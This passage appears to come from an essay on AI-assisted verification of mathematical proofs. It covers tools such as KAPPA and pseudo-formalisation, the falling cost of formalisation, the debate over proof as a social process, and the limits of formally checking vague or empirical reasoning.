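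She and Wang tested KAPPA on three published papers, using versions from before the authors had corrected them. It found the known error in all three, at the same step the authors identified in their corrections. In one paper, the authors had described a corollary as "a direct consequence" of a theorem. KAPPA found that one of the theorem's conditions fails for part of the range the corollary covers, a problem the authors pointed out only seven years after posting the paper. The sample was small, and She and Wang chose the papers because they contained errors, so the test provides little evidence about how often KAPPA would raise a false alarm on a sound paper.

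In the pseudo-formalisation method of Barkallah and colleagues, a language model rewrites a proof as a set of modules in ordinary English rather than a formal language. Each module states its premises, its conclusion and the argument connecting them. The model then checks each module separately, taking the results of earlier modules as given. A last step determines whether the flaws the model found are serious enough to fail the proof.

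In one olympiad proof, an early lemma showed that a set S cannot contain both d and −d. A later lemma used this result as if it meant that all nonzero elements of S have the same sign, but the set {1, −2} satisfies only the first condition. The mismatch is easy to see once the later lemma's premises are written out in full.

Barkallah and colleagues compared pseudo-formalisation with asking the same model to grade the original proof. On 200 AI-written competition proofs, both approaches found around 90% of the wrong steps, but pseudo-formalisation raised fewer false alarms. On 100 research papers with 109 known errors, it found substantially more of the errors. The advantage is probably greater for long papers because the model never has to process the whole argument at once.

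Others have tried different compromises. *Verifiable Auto-Formalization of Mathematics Using a Relaxed Natural Formal Language* (2026) translates proofs into a formal language designed to stay close to ordinary mathematical writing, and *Evaluating Research-Level Math Proofs via Strict Step-Level Verification* (2026) checks ordinary proofs one step at a time. The main attraction of pseudo-formalisation is that it works on proofs that use definitions missing from Mathlib. But a language model replaces the kernel, so a pass is still one judge's opinion and can be wrong in the same ways as any AI judge's.

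### What formalisation costs now

Formal proof used to be too laborious for most purposes. Langley (2026), in *We have proof automation now*, cites seL4, a project to verify an operating system's core. Its engineers spent about ten times as long on proofs as on designing and writing the software, and needed more than 20 lines of proof for each line of code. She and Wang say that formalising a single statistics paper can take an expert weeks.

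AI systems have reduced this to hours or days of machine time. *Lean for the working mathematician* (Taylor, 2026) gives instructions that any mathematician with a subscription to a leading AI model can follow to verify their own papers. KAPPA runs unattended for hours on one paper.

Very large proofs also need large computers. Buzzard ran out of memory when he tried to compile the 13 million lines of Anthropic's Fermat proof on his own machine, and succeeded only after the company lent him one with 96 processor cores and 500 gigabytes of memory. Of everything that verification requires, the time people spend reading definitions has fallen least. Reading them may take minutes for a theorem that Mathlib can already state, but apparently nobody has yet finished doing so for the classification of finite simple groups.

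### Whether proof is a social process

In 1979 Richard De Millo, Richard Lipton and Alan Perlis argued that people come to trust a theorem through a social process in which mathematicians read it, doubt it, simplify it, teach it and use it in other work. They held that formal derivations contribute little to that trust, and that formal verification could never do for computer programs what proofs do for mathematics. William Thurston later made the related argument that the main product of mathematics is people's understanding, and that formal checks are not the main reason mathematics is reliable.

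The objection now looks weak as an account of how to find errors. Vladimir Voevodsky discovered years after publication that a key lemma in one of his important papers was wrong. He said this happened because nobody checks a trusted author's hard technical arguments in detail. No social process could have checked 250,000 pages in a day, yet the Riemann proof now has stronger support than most theorems published in journals.

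The objection is much stronger when applied to definitions. Mathlib's version of the zeta function is trustworthy because people have read it, proved things with it and argued about odd details such as its value at 1. This is essentially the process that De Millo, Lipton and Perlis described, and an AI-generated library that nobody else uses has not been through it. In *How to Formalize All of Mathematics*, Avigad, Buzzard and colleagues (2026) support large-scale formalisation but warn that doing it badly would be more likely to cause lasting damage than merely to waste resources.

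Benjamin Friedman, a mathematician in Montreal, says in Proofs and Prompts' *Human skepticism and formal verification* (2026) that he believes claims Lean has verified, but regards this as an appeal to authority, because he does not know that a result is true until he has studied it and convinced himself. The comparison with authority goes a little far, since anyone with a big enough computer can rerun the check. But Friedman is right that Lean's check doesn't give readers the understanding that comes from working through a proof. They need that understanding to extend the method, though not to mark the proof right or wrong.

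### Reasoning that nobody can yet formalise

Some mathematical results can't yet be formally verified, but only because the libraries lack the necessary definitions. KAPPA marks such results as unfinished and doesn't count them against the paper. AI systems can write the missing definitions quickly, so the obstacle is increasingly the shortage of people to check them.

Other reasoning is too vague to translate. Some of the students' steps that *LeanSide* mistranslated were ambiguous, and others were not really statements. Much expert reasoning is also too vague, such as the claim that an approach looks promising or that a result is important. The safety researchers who disagreed about research proposals had no formal statements to compare, and to write one they would have had to settle most of what they disagreed about.

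When an argument is about the world, Lean can check that its conclusion follows from the stated assumptions, but not that the assumptions are true. OpenAI's theorem is about the Navier–Stokes equations, and experiments have to test whether real water follows them. In medicine and the social sciences, most of the doubt is about data and measurement. Fukui suggests that the nearest equivalent to formal verification there is to publish the data and let a computer rerun the analysis. This would catch mistakes in calculation, but somebody would still have to judge whether a questionnaire measured what the researchers say it did.
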